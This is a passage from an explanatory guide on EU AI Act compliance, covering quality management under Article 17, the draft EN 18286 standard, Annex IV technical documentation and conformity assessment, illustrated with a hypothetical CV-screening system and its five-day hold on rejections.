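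Green and the Act partly agree on testing. Green would keep human oversight but require evidence that it works before an agency adopts an algorithm, along with public approval of the agency's reasons. Article 9 requires testing before sale but not public approval. Testing also can't resolve Green's remaining objection that good oversight may make an unjust use of AI look respectable. That objection concerns whether a use should exist at all, which the Act addresses mainly through its short list of banned uses.

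Green's proposal for running the experiments would suit a provider with a limited budget. Developers first test the arrangement on ordinary people, which is quick and cheap, and fix any problems before testing it on practitioners. For the CV system, a first round with online volunteers might show that hardly anybody notices the alert for unreadable dates, and the provider could redesign the alert before paying for recruiters' time. If the recruiters still catch too few errors in the second round, Green's advice for algorithms that need too many overrides applies, and the provider should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

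## What does the quality management system add?

Suppose the recruiters in the second round catch enough errors, and the provider sells the CV-screening system with its five-day hold on rejections. Eight months later, a large customer complains that applicants wait too long for an answer, and a product manager cuts the hold to one day. The risk management file and the test results still describe a five-day hold, and nobody has worked out how many wrongful rejections now go out before a recruiter sees them. The provider controlled this risk properly when it designed the system, but it had no routine requiring the product manager to ask before changing the hold.

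Article 17 requires such routines. Risk management under Article 9 concerns whether the risks of one AI system are under control, while quality management concerns whether the organisation reliably controls such risks for every high-risk system it sells. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's standard on quality management, therefore requires documentation common to all the provider's systems. If the provider finds a fault in one system, it also has to determine whether the fault affects the others. For instance, a broken override button in the CV system may be in a component that the company's interview tool also uses.

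The draft separates risks to the quality management system from the risks of an AI system. Clause 6.1 would cover the risk that the company loses the only employee who knows how to test oversight with people, while Clause 8.1 would cover the risk that recruiters miss wrongful rejections. Losing the employee harms no applicant directly, but the company's next product may reach the market with an oversight screen that nobody has tested properly.

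The draft also defines "quality" as fulfilling regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas in ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality includes what customers expect. The product manager gave the customer a better product by the ISO 9001 definition, but a worse one by the draft's definition unless the company can show that recruiters still catch enough errors within a day.

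### What the elements of Article 17 do for oversight

Article 17(1) lists thirteen elements, (a) to (m). The table groups them by their use for oversight, with the five-day hold as the example.

| Points | What the provider must have | Use for the five-day hold |
|---|---|---|
| (a), (e) | A compliance strategy, including procedures for modifications, and the technical specifications it applies | The provider decides how to show that the hold meets Article 14 and how it will review changes |
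| (b), (c), (d) | Procedures for design, development, quality control, testing and validation | The hold becomes a written requirement, and the provider tests it before sale |
| (f) | Data management | The provider keeps its test CVs out of the training data |
| (g) | The Article 9 risk management system | The file explains which harm the hold reduces, and by how much |
| (h), (i) | Post-market monitoring and reporting of serious incidents | The provider learns whether recruiters use the five days |
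| (j), (k) | Communication with authorities, customers and others, and record-keeping | The provider can tell customers about a change and find the test results years later |
| (l), (m) | Resources, and an accountability framework for management and staff | Somebody has the time and authority to refuse a shorter hold |

Point (e) requires substantial work on oversight because no cited standard covers Article 14 yet. Under clause 4.4.3 of the draft, a provider that relies on its own solution has to identify the relevant legal requirements in the technical documentation, justify its measures, and include objective evidence that the system meets those requirements. The draft gives the example of a maker of AI fall detectors that develops its own technical solution from an in-depth risk assessment. The CV provider likewise can't just cite a standard for the five-day hold, so it has to argue that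 the hold works.

### From a risk control to a testable requirement

EN 18286 is on sale, but the freely available text is the October 2025 draft, which failed its enquiry. Clause numbers here follow the draft's contents list because several headings in the online copy are misnumbered. BSI, the British standards body, says the published standard covers the same subjects in almost the same order. It also says the standard focuses primarily on providers of high-risk systems, which the draft's scope clause doesn't mention. The steps below are therefore probably still in the published standard, but the wording may have changed, so a provider should check each clause against the published text.

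Under clause 8.3.2, the provider translates the law into explicit features that developers can build. The resulting list of system requirements must include human oversight and, separately, any requirements that follow from the risk controls. The five-day hold belongs under both. Listing both is useful because a team that works only from Article 14 may build a stop button that reduces none of the risks in its file, and a team that works only from the file may leave out a function that Article 14 requires of every system.

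Each requirement must be complete, unambiguous, possible to verify or validate, and consistent with the others. "Recruiters have enough time to review rejections" is too vague to test, but an engineer can test "The system sends no rejection until five working days after a recruiter can first see it, and never sends one that a recruiter has blocked." If another requirement promised applicants an answer within 24 hours, checking for conflicts could also have exposed the product manager's problem much earlier.

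Clause 8.4 then requires both verification and validation. Verification confirms, through objective evidence, that the system meets its specified requirements. Validation also establishes whether those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. Engineers can verify the hold by creating test rejections and checking that none leaves before the fifth day. But a hold that passes this test can still fail applicants if reviews fall behind. In the earlier example, a single recruiter with 250 cases a day is more than five days behind after about nine working days. Validation should reveal this problem because the draft requires the provider to take into account the instructions for use, which should state the staffing and review time the hold depends on.

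The plans for both must include numerical limits or other suitable measures for accepting the results. Verification plans must also suit foreseeable misuse and set out the test conditions, so that someone else can repeat the test. For oversight, those conditions would include the recruiters' experience, the minutes per application and the share of outputs that are wrong. After validation, the provider evaluates the risk again. If it assumed that recruiters notice 60% of errors and the test shows 45%, it records 45% in the risk management file.

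The draft doesn't set the limits. A company could require recruiters to notice 10% of errors, meet that limit easily and still comply fully with clause 8.4. Whether 10% is enough depends on the company's risk acceptability criteria, which are part of risk management.

For risks to fundamental rights, the draft suggests that the provider gather further evidence by consulting people the system may affect, testing its risk controls in real-world conditions, or asking independent experts from several disciplines to review the controls. One example calls it essential to consult workers and their representatives about a recruitment system, although the clause it illustrates is only a recommendation. Applicants might point out, for instance, that a wrong decision would be easier to challenge if the rejection email named a person to contact, which a test with recruiters would be unlikely to reveal.

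### Who approves the measure, and what they need to know

Clause 5.3.3 requires the provider to assign the approval of risk control measures to a specific role. If the CV company gives this role to its head of compliance, the product manager can't shorten the hold alone. The rules on documents support this by requiring the function that originally approved a document, or another designated function with access to the background, to review and approve any change to it.

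The draft doesn't require the person in this role to be independent of product development or sales. Keeping the role separate from both would be wiser, especially if a measure accounts for much of the risk reduction, because a company could otherwise let a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date give the approval. The provider may outsource roles but remains responsible for the result.

The person who approves an oversight measure must also be able to judge it. Clause 7.2 requires the provider to determine what competence its staff need, keep evidence that they have it, and evaluate whether any training worked. In doing so, it must consider foreseeable misuse, effects on the people concerned, and the system's usability for different users, including people with disabilities. For oversight, somebody should understand how people respond to automated advice, which a team of software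 engineers may know little about. The provider can bring in this expertise from outside.

The duty covers only people who work under the provider's control, so it doesn't cover the recruiters, whose competence is the employer's responsibility. A provider can therefore have perfect training records even if its customers' overseers have had no training.

Clause 7.1 includes time among the resources the provider must supply. If a proper test with recruiters takes six weeks and management schedules the release for two weeks after the model is finished, the quality management system has already failed, because the provider hasn't allowed enough time for the test.

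### Suppliers and later changes

The CV system may depend on companies the provider barely knows. Clause 9.2 covers external products, components, data and services. The provider needs criteria for choosing suppliers, in proportion to the AI system's risks, and has to monitor and re-evaluate those suppliers. The clause also applies to outside testing services. If an agency supplies students instead of working recruiters for the oversight test, the provider can infer little from the measured catch rate about how its customers' recruiters would perform.

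Under the draft, the provider must document that everything it buys stays within the control of its quality management system. This is hard for a small company that builds on a model from one of the largest AI developers, since it probably can't audit that developer. But the draft distinguishes controls on the supplier from controls on what it supplies, and the provider can still test the model. It could rerun its planted-error tests on each new version before customers receive it.

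Article 25(4) gives the provider some leverage by requiring a written agreement with its suppliers. The current text, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), exempts suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless they publish a general-purpose AI model. If the CV company uses a free and open-source library to extract dates from CVs, the library's developers do not have to sign such an agreement, and the company has to find out for itself how often the library misreads a two-column layout.

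Clause 9.3 requires the provider to review planned and unintended changes and to check that the risks remain acceptable. Suppose, with invented figures, that the provider has cut the CV system's rate of wrongful rejections to 1% of 10,000 applicants a month. A supplier then updates the model three times, and each update raises the rate by 0.15 percentage points. Recruiters check a random half of the applications, and 71.5% of the errors remain after their review.

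| Version | Wrongful rejections by the system | Left after review | Within the limit of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 72 | Yes |
| First update | 115 | 82 | Yes |
| Second update | 130 | 93 | Yes |
| Third update | 145 | 104 | No |

A team that compares each update only with the previous version sees the same small change three times. It has to compare the total change with the limit to notice that the third update makes the risk unacceptable. The draft suggests assessing the cumulative impact of changes that the provider plans in advance, such as regular retraining, but doesn't require it.

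The shorter hold is a planned change, so the provider would have to review its effect on risk before release. The draft also requires validation of modifications that are not substantial. The provider would need to show that recruiters can stop enough wrong rejections in one day, and would have to update its documentation to match.

### What Annex ZA leaves out

Annex ZA, which matches the standard's clauses to the articles of the Act, determines what a provider gains from the standard's citation in the Official Journal. The table in the October 2025 draft covers Article 17(1), Article 72 on post-market monitoring, and the first sentence of Article 11(1) on technical documentation, but not Article 14.

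The quality management system is linked to Article 9 only through Article 17(1)(g). For this point, the table refers to clause 8.1, on the condition that the provider uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9. Clause 8.1 is a short paragraph that requires a risk management system and mentions that the provider can use prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management, for this. The provider therefore has to show separately that it complies with Article 9.

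When certifying the quality management system, an auditor can confirm that the CV company turns oversight measures into requirements, sets limits, assigns approval and follows its own procedures. The certificate doesn't show that recruiters notice 60% of errors, or that 60% is enough, though a customer might think it does.

Still, the quality management system has some value as evidence of oversight. Article 17(1) requires a system that ensures compliance with the Act, and clause 10.1 of the draft treats a quality management system as effective only if the AI systems within its scope also meet the requirements. If a company's oversight measures keep failing in use, its quality management system is probably defective, even if its documents are in order. An auditor who finds that the company sets its limits after seeing the results has reason to doubt all its claims about oversight.

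The published annex may differ from the draft. In *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the law firm CMS expects auditors and authorities to use the annex to check which legal obligations a company has covered.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

The Commission's view is that a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management, is not enough to show that a company meets Article 17. ETUC reports that the standard is not intended to be harmonised under the Act. The European committees put it to an enquiry that ran until February 2026, with a view to adopting it as a European standard, and BSI now refers to it as "BS EN ISO/IEC 42001". The "EN" marks it as a European standard but doesn't give it the legal effect of one cited under the Act.

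Article 17 also differs from the existing standards in content, according to slides for a July 2026 webinar (BSI, 2026). It requires design, verification and validation for each AI system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for processes and lets the company select its controls. Article 17 also requires a compliance strategy that covers conformity assessment, and BSI found no equivalent in ISO/IEC 42001. According to CMS, these differences arise because ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001 focus on the organisation, whereas EN 18286 focuses on whether each AI system conforms to the law.

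A company could have a certificate, a sensible policy on human oversight and an active ethics committee, but no written requirement, acceptance limit or test result for the five-day hold. An authority that asks how the CV system meets Article 14 would learn little from the certificate.

The work done to get the certificate is still useful. The draft of EN 18286 adapts several clauses from ISO/IEC 42001, including those on management responsibility and quality objectives, and its rule on recording corrective actions is identical. CMS expects that most organisations can adapt their existing systems instead of starting again. An annex to the draft compares the two standards, but mostly by matching headings, such as "Support" with "Support", so a company would have to compare the requirements themselves to find what its system lacks.

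### Medical device manufacturers

Manufacturers of medical devices already need a quality management system under device law. Article 17(3) of the AI Act lets them add the elements the Act requires to that system, and the draft of EN 18286 recommends this for companies that use ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices. The manufacturer of the tumour software would therefore not need a second set of procedures. The screen that initially hides the software's marks can go through the same design controls as any other safety feature.

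The existing procedures need some additions, though. EN ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, covers harm to health, property and the environment, while the AI Act also covers fundamental rights. If the software misses more tumours in patients from one ethnic group, the manufacturer has to consider discrimination as well as missed diagnoses.

The manufacturer can also build on its existing user testing. IEC 62366-1 covers usability engineering, the process of finding and reducing errors people make when using a device. A manufacturer may have tested whether radiologists can find the controls and read the marks correctly. For Article 14, it should also test cases in which the screen works perfectly but the software's answer is wrong.

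The 2026 amendment makes a combined quality management system easier to assess. Under the new Article 43(3), an assessment under device law must also cover the quality management system that Article 17 requires. According to a recital, manufacturers can include the AI aspects in their existing system when the assessment covers both laws.

Guidance on how the laws fit together is still developing. MDCG 2025-6, a non-binding set of questions and answers from 2025, covers the overlap between device law and the AI Act, but it predates the amendment. The Commission should publish new guidelines on integration by 1 August 2027. By 2 August 2027, it must also adopt rules that specify where product law already provides equal or better protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act need not apply in full. These rules could affect human oversight and quality management, but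 they must not reduce the overall level of protection. A manufacturer that builds a combined system now should record which procedure serves which law, so that it can later remove duplicates without removing a safeguard.

### Banks

Under Article 17(4), banks and other financial institutions generally fulfil the duty to have a quality management system by complying with the internal governance rules that EU financial services law already sets for them. They must still meet points (g), (h) and (i) of Article 17(1), which cover risk management, post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents.

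The bank that scores loan applicants with its own model can therefore use its existing committees and approval procedures, but it must still have a risk management system under Article 9 and comply with Article 14 in full. This relief does not extend to a software company that sells a credit model to banks, unless the company is itself a regulated financial institution.

Existing bank procedures may overlook the people whom the AI Act protects. A committee that reviews credit models will naturally look for loans that customers might not repay. If the model wrongly refuses a reliable applicant, the bank loses a little interest income, but the applicant may lose the chance to buy a home. The committee should therefore see how many wrongful refusals staff catch, as well as the expected credit losses, before it approves an oversight measure.

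### Relief for smaller firms

The original Act let only microenterprises, the smallest firms, meet the quality management duty in a simplified way. The amendment of July 2026 extends this relief. According to the recitals, the simplified option should now be open to all small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), broadly firms with fewer than 250 staff. Small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 staff, get less relief. Both categories are also defined by financial limits.

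| Provider | Quality management in proportion to size, Article 17(2) | Simplified quality management for certain elements, Article 63(1) | Simplified form for technical documentation, Article 11(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SME without partner or linked enterprises | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SME with partner or linked enterprises | Yes | No | Yes |
| Small mid-cap | Yes | No | Yes |
| Larger company | Yes | No | No |

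A start-up with only a few employees can lose the relief under Article 63(1) if a large software company owns 30% of it, because the relief excludes companies that have partner or linked enterprises. The EU definition of a partner enterprise makes exceptions for some investors, including venture capital companies, so a start-up should check who its shareholders are before relying on the relief.

Article 63(1) covers only "certain elements" of quality management, which the Commission has to specify in guidelines. The amendment sets no deadline for the guidelines. A small firm that drops a procedure before the Commission issues them risks dropping one that the Act still requires.

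Scaling down procedures for a small firm does not lower the standard for oversight. Article 17(2) requires providers of every size to maintain the rigour and level of protection needed for compliance, and Article 63(1) leaves the requirements for high-risk systems unchanged. Draft EN 18286 marks Article 17(2) as "not covered", so following the standard would give a small firm no presumption that it has scaled its procedures down correctly.

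One person at the twenty-person company that sells a hiring tool might be responsible for risk controls, supplier checks and contact with authorities. A one-page form could be enough for reviewing changes. But if somebody wants to shorten the time recruiters have to stop a rejection, the form has to include an assessment of how this affects the risk, and the company has to test that assessment before it releases the change.

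## What must the technical documentation contain?

The technical documentation has to make sense on its own, unlike the twenty-person company's one-page change form, where a colleague can explain anything unclear. National authorities and notified bodies use the documentation to assess whether a system complies with the Act, and they may read it years after the people who designed the oversight have left.

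According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the provider must draw up the technical documentation before it sells the system or puts it into service, and must keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Section 2 requirements, including human oversight, and give authorities and notified bodies the information they need "in a clear and comprehensive form". A provider that starts writing it only when an authority contacts it has broken this rule, even if its oversight measures work well.

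### What Annex IV requires on oversight

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents in nine points, which the July 2026 amendment left unchanged. The information is required only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", so a company that sells only software can leave out photographs of the product's exterior but must still cover human oversight.

Annex IV mentions oversight in two places. Point 2(e) requires an "assessment of the human oversight measures needed in accordance with Article 14". This assessment is part of the description of how the provider developed the system, so it is the natural place to explain which risks need human oversight, how long the person responsible has to act, and why the provider chose a five-day hold over approval of every rejection. The assessment must also cover the technical measures that deployers need to interpret the system's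 outputs.

Point 3 covers the "monitoring, functioning and control" of the finished system. It includes the oversight measures again, but refers to the interpretation aids "put in place", while point 2(e) refers to those "needed". An assessor can compare the two. If the point 2(e) assessment concludes that recruiters need to see the extracted dates beside the original CV, but the description of the finished system mentions only a score, the provider has either dropped a measure or failed to document it.

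Point 3 also requires a description of the system's limitations, its accuracy for specific groups, and the foreseeable sources of risk. If the CV-screening system is less accurate for applicants with career gaps, this should appear in the same part of the file as the measures that help recruiters notice it.

Point 2(g) requires the provider to describe its testing, including the metrics it used to measure compliance with the Section 2 requirements. The file must contain "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". If recruiters failed two oversight tests and passed a third, the file must include all three reports, and an assessor can ask whether the provider improved the screen or just repeated the test until recruiters passed by chance.

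Several other points bear on oversight less directly.

| Annex IV point | What the file must contain | Use for the CV system |
|---|---|---|
| 1(h) | Instructions for use and, where applicable, a basic description of the deployer's interface | What the employer has to arrange, and what recruiters see |
| 2(b) | Key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions, and any trade-offs | Why recruiters check half the applications, at three minutes each |
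| 2(f) | Where applicable, changes the provider determined in advance | Regular retraining, and how the provider retests oversight afterwards |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit the system | Why the provider counts wrongful overrides as well as corrected errors |
| 5 | A detailed description of the risk management system | How the provider identified wrongful rejections and judged the remaining risk |
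| 6 | Relevant changes over the system's life | The cut in the hold from five days to one |
| 7 | Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead | The provider's own case for the hold |
| 8 | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | The provider's formal statement that the system complies |
| 9 | The system for evaluating performance after sale, with the monitoring plan | How the provider will know whether recruiters still catch errors |

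Article 11(1) requires the file to demonstrate compliance with Article 9, so the provider should at least summarise the results of its risk management and refer to the records behind them. A narrow reading of point 5 would let a provider describe its procedures in general terms without ever disclosing what it found, and it could use the same text for every product it sells. Such a description cannot demonstrate that the risk of this CV system is acceptable.

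The monitoring plan must exist before the first sale, because Article 72(3) makes it part of the technical documentation. The amended text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires the Commission to adopt guidance with a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules apply to the CV system. A provider needn't wait for the template, since it will be voluntary, according to a Commission text republished as the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. AESIA's *Technical documentation guideline* helps with the whole file, and the agency's oversight guide lists the oversight documents it recommends.

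### Four sets of records

Providers can easily confuse the technical documentation with three other sets of records. They differ in what they cover and who reads them.

- The risk management file covers the risks of one system. For the CV system it holds the analysis of wrongful rejections, the limit of 100 a month, the test plan, and the estimates with and without recruiters. The draft risk management standard, in the sample from iTeh Standards, has an annex on objective evidence for risk acceptability criteria, so the file should also explain why the limit is 100.
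- The quality management documentation covers all the provider's systems. It contains, for example, the procedure for approving a change to any oversight measure, but not the length of the hold in the CV system. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 from CEN-CENELEC requires the provider to write it for auditors, in an official EU language, and to keep it available to notified bodies and authorities.
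- The technical documentation covers one system and makes the case that it complies. It explains why the CV system needs a hold, how the hold works, and what the tests showed.
- The instructions for use tell the deployer how to use and oversee one system. For the CV system, they state what recruiters must do during the five days and how many hours they need.

The technical documentation connects the other three. It includes the instructions for use under point 1(h), and draft EN 18286 allows it to refer to written evidence that the provider keeps elsewhere. The provider can therefore keep the full risk analysis in the risk management file and cite the relevant entry, as long as an assessor can find and open it. The same applies to the provider's general procedure for approving changes.

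It is safer to state a detail in one document and refer to it elsewhere than to copy it. If four documents each give the hold as "five working days", somebody who changes it may update only one of them. The instructions for use should still give the detail in full, because they have to make sense on their own. Under the draft risk management standard, technical documentation is not "accompanying documentation", so the employer shouldn't expect to receive it with the product, and a warning that appears only there won't reach recruiters.

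DIN lists separate clauses on instructions for use and technical documentation in the oversight draft. The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), also has a clause on each. The oversight draft has a further heading for the documentation of remote biometric identification systems, under which a provider would need to show how it keeps the two reviewers independent.

The system version links the four sets. Clause 9.1.1 of the EN 18286 draft requires procedures that link each version of a system to its instructions, its technical documentation and all the written evidence the standard requires. The provider must also be able to identify which companies it supplied with each version. If an employer using version 2.3 reports a problem, the provider can look up whether it tested oversight on version 2.3 or only on version 2.0.

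### Tracing one risk from hazard to monitoring

A traceability table shows how the records for a single risk fit together. The Act doesn't require one, but without it an assessor has to reconstruct the links from hundreds of pages. The entries in the table below are invented. To keep the table short, career gaps are treated as the only cause of the CV system's wrongful rejections. A real file would trace each risk scenario separately and then add up the remaining risks.

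| Item | Illustrative entry | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The model marks down career gaps, so the system rejects suitable applicants | Risk management file; Annex IV, point 3 |
| Risk before control | 300 wrongful rejections a month among 10,000 applicants; the limit is 100 | Risk management file |
| Measures | Retraining cuts the errors to 100. The system then holds each rejection for five working days while recruiters check a random half of all applications | Risk management file; points 2(e) and 3 |
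| Requirement | The system sends no rejection before the hold ends, and none that a recruiter has blocked | Point 2(b) |
| Test and result | None of 200 test rejections left early. Thirty recruiters corrected 107 of 150 planted errors in time (minimum 100) and wrongly rejected 3 of 600 suitable shortlisted applicants (maximum 5) | Point 2(g), with signed reports |
| Residual risk | About 92 wrongful rejections a month with recruiters, 100 without | Risk management file |
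| Line in the instructions | "Provide 250 recruiter hours a month, or three minutes for each of 5,000 applications" | Instructions for use; point 1(h) |
| Monitoring indicator | Recruiters overturn about 28 rejections a month; the provider investigates if the number falls below 18 | Monitoring plan; point 9 |

In the earlier calculation, recruiters see half of the 100 errors and correct 57% of those in time, which leaves a residual risk of about 72 errors. The provider also assumes that recruiters wrongly reject up to 2% of the 1,000 suitable applicants on the shortlist, which adds up to 20 errors and brings the total to about 92. Both assumptions are cautious. At the rates in the test, the total would be about 69. The minimum of 100 corrected errors out of 150 (67%) is well above 57% to allow for chance and for similarity among each recruiter's results.

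With both figures in the file, an assessor can see that retraining removes 200 wrongful rejections a month, while the recruiters remove a net 8 on the cautious estimate. The assessor should therefore examine the evidence for the retraining most closely.

An assessor can also start with the instructions and check them against the test report. The instructions give recruiters three minutes for each application, so the report should show that recruiters in the test had three minutes too. If they had six, the provider has no evidence for the 57%, and its estimate of the residual risk is also unsupported.

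The table also helps when the product manager wants to shorten the hold to one day. The hazard and the risk before control stay the same, but the provider has to revisit every later row. It might find that recruiters who correct 107 errors within five days correct only 40 within one day. It would then know before release that the shorter hold fails the provider's test.

### What an assessor cannot do with "a human reviews all decisions"

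If a provider replaced the whole table with "A human reviews all decisions," the statement may be true, but an assessor would have almost nothing to check.

| What the sentence leaves out | What an assessor cannot check |
|---|---|
| The harm that the review should prevent | Whether reviewers look for the right errors |
| Who the reviewer is | Whether that person has the competence and authority to overrule the system |
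| When the review happens | Whether the reviewer can stop a rejection or only apologise for it |
| What the reviewer sees and can do | Whether a misread date is visible, and whether blocking the email works |
| Time and staffing | Whether reviewing "all" decisions is possible, since 10,000 applications at three minutes each take 500 hours a month |
| The test and its threshold | Whether reviewers catch errors or approve everything |
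| The residual risk and the limit | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| The line in the instructions | Whether the employer knows that it has to supply the reviewer |
| The monitoring indicator | Whether anybody would notice if the review stopped working |

"Recruiters check a random half of all applications" is a better entry than a claim that people review all decisions, even though it sounds like weaker protection, if the provider adds the missing details. An assessor can then compare it with the logs, the staffing and the test results. The claim about all decisions is also risky for the provider, because a single unreviewed rejection would prove it false.

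A longer text can have the same defect. An assessor could read ten pages on the company's commitment to human-centred AI and still not know when the email goes out. Article 11 requires the file to demonstrate compliance, so the provider should expect an authority to find the file deficient if evidence is missing, even if the recruiters do excellent work.

### When no cited standard covers oversight

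Point 7 of Annex IV requires the provider to list the harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal that it has applied in full or in part. If it has applied none, it must give "a detailed description of the solutions adopted" to meet the Section 2 requirements and list any other relevant standards and technical specifications it used.

Read literally, the wording would let a provider that follows EN 18286, on quality management, name that standard and describe nothing else, because it has applied a cited standard. That would be a mistake, because EN 18286 doesn't explain how to design oversight into a product, and Article 11(1) still requires the file to show compliance with Article 14. The draft of EN 18286 closes this gap by also requiring the provider to justify its own solutions where a cited standard doesn't fully cover a requirement.

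For the hold, the CV company could record four things:

1. The part of Article 14 that the hold serves, here the ability to override or reverse an output under paragraph 4(d).
2. The solution, with the exact requirement and the software version.
3. Why the solution is enough for this risk, and which alternatives the company rejected.
4. The evidence, with references to the signed test reports.

The company may also follow the draft oversight standard. It would then list the draft among the other specifications it applied, giving the draft's date and the clauses used. Following a draft gives no presumption of conformity, so the company still needs the argument and the evidence. If the Commission later cites the final standard, the company can compare its solution with the published text and replace part of its argument with a reference to the standard.

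The EN 18286 draft also mentions common specifications, which the Commission can adopt in an implementing act. The draft treats them like cited standards, so a provider that uses one only has to document which requirements the specification covers.

### Keeping the file for ten years

Article 18 requires the provider to keep documents available to national authorities for ten years after it places the system on the market or puts it into service. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* reproduces the list: the technical documentation, the quality management documentation, any changes that notified bodies approved, any decisions and other documents they issued, and the EU declaration of conformity. The rule starts to apply on the same dates as the other high-risk duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* page. If the CV company first sells its system on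 2 December 2027, it must keep these documents until at least December 2037.

Article 18 doesn't name the risk management file or the instructions for use. It covers the instructions because they are part of the technical documentation, but whether it covers the risk management file is less clear. If the technical documentation relies on an entry in that file, the provider should keep the entry as long as the documentation itself, so that an assessor can still check it in year eight. The same applies to recordings and raw results from the oversight test.

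The paragraph also doesn't specify whether a new version starts a new ten-year period. A cautious provider would count from the last date it supplied each version and keep the old files separately. Overwriting the version 2.0 files with those for version 3.0 would keep the documentation up to date but destroy the evidence about the system that rejected somebody in 2028.

Ten years may also be too short. The draft of EN 18286 requires the provider to keep documents for at least the lifetime it has defined for the system. If the manufacturer of the tumour software has defined a lifetime of fifteen years, it would have to keep the file for at least that long.

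### One file for products under several laws

The tumour software falls under medical device law as well as the AI Act. For products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, Article 11(2) requires "a single set of technical documentation" containing the information required by the AI Act and by those laws. The manufacturer can add the Annex IV material to its existing device file.

A single technical file helps prevent the manufacturer from giving conflicting accounts of the same safeguard. If the device section describes the radiologist's first reading as a protection against missed tumours but the AI section calls it optional, a notified body is more likely to notice the contradiction when both sections are in one file. The manufacturer should still mark which law each part of the file addresses, as with its combined quality management system.

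The July 2026 amendment took machinery out of this arrangement. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, machinery law moves from Section A to Section B of Annex I. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to systems under Section B, and Article 11 isn't one of them. The documentation duties for a robot arm with an AI safety component therefore come from machinery law, unless the system is also high-risk for another reason.

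### The simplified form for smaller firms

Small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified manner. To do so, they must use a form that the Commission has to establish and that notified bodies must accept for conformity assessment. Article 11 sets no deadline for the form, and the Commission does not appear to have published it as of early December 2026.

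Article 11(1) requires any small firm that chooses simplified documentation to use the official form, so the option is unavailable until the form exists. The twenty-person company should therefore prepare the full Annex IV contents, most of which it would need for the form anyway.

If the short form has only one small box for human oversight, the company could be even more tempted to write a weak entry such as "a human reviews all decisions". It would do better to use the box to describe the hold in two lines and refer to its traceability table, and to keep the signed test reports where an authority can see them.

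## Who checks the evidence, and what do they look for?

For most systems in Annex III, nobody outside the provider has to read the technical documentation before the system goes on sale. The twenty-person company assesses its own hiring tool, signs a declaration that the tool complies with the Act, and starts selling it. An authority may ask for the traceability table and test reports years later, if it asks at all.

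### The two routes to conformity

The Act has two conformity assessment procedures. Under Annex VI (internal control), the provider assesses itself. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Article 43* page explains when each applies.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, such as hiring, credit and education | The provider alone, under Annex VI |
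| Biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III, if the provider has fully applied cited standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems in point 1 | A notified body, under Annex VII |
| Products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as the tumour software | Whoever the product law specifies, often a notified body |

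The CV company has to use Annex VI. It can pay an outside expert to review its oversight test, which may well be worth the money, but it can't apply for an Annex VII certificate.

Who assesses a biometric system depends on the standards. No cited standard covers oversight yet, so a company selling facial recognition would currently need a notified body to assess its system. If the Commission cites the missing standards in time, the company could apply them and do the assessment itself. New standards could therefore reduce outside scrutiny of the only systems for which the Act requires two people to confirm each result.

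When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body under Annex VII. The same authority would then have to investigate the oversight measures it had approved if they failed.

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, a manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Section 2 requirements, including oversight. Under the same article, a manufacturer needn't choose an outside assessment merely because its product contains a high-risk AI system as a safety component, if the product law doesn't require one. These two rules are hard to reconcile while no cited standard covers oversight, so a manufacturer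 should ask its authority before relying on the second.

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Germany's accreditation body in a personal capacity, argues that classifying AI products by whether other product laws require an outside assessment doesn't adequately consider risks specific to AI. Since the 2026 amendment, needing an outside assessment no longer makes a product high-risk if the only reason for the assessment is something that doesn't affect health or safety, such as harmless radio interference.

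An outside assessment is not fully independent either. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess.

The exemption for hiring and credit systems may not last. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend all or part of the Annex VII procedure to the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. If many self-assessed files contain weak evidence on oversight, the Commission would have a reason to use this power.

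### What the provider checks when it assesses itself

The Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI* page lists three checks for the provider. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Section 2 requirements. It verifies that the design and development process and the post-market monitoring are consistent with that documentation.

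The second check is a review of documents. An employee of the CV company could read that recruiters corrected 107 of 150 planted errors, compare this with the minimum of 100, and conclude that the hold meets the company's threshold. Annex VI doesn't explicitly require anyone to repeat the test or ask whether the errors were realistic. The third check is more likely to expose a problem, because it compares the file with what the company did. If the file describes a five-day hold and the developers built a one-day hold, the person doing the check should find out.

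Annex VI doesn't require that person to be independent of the development team. A company could let the designer of the hold assess it, but the designer is probably the person least likely to notice a missing risk scenario. Even a company of twenty would do better to have someone who did not work on the measure trace one risk through the file, trigger a test rejection and write down every point where evidence is missing.

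### What a notified body can ask for

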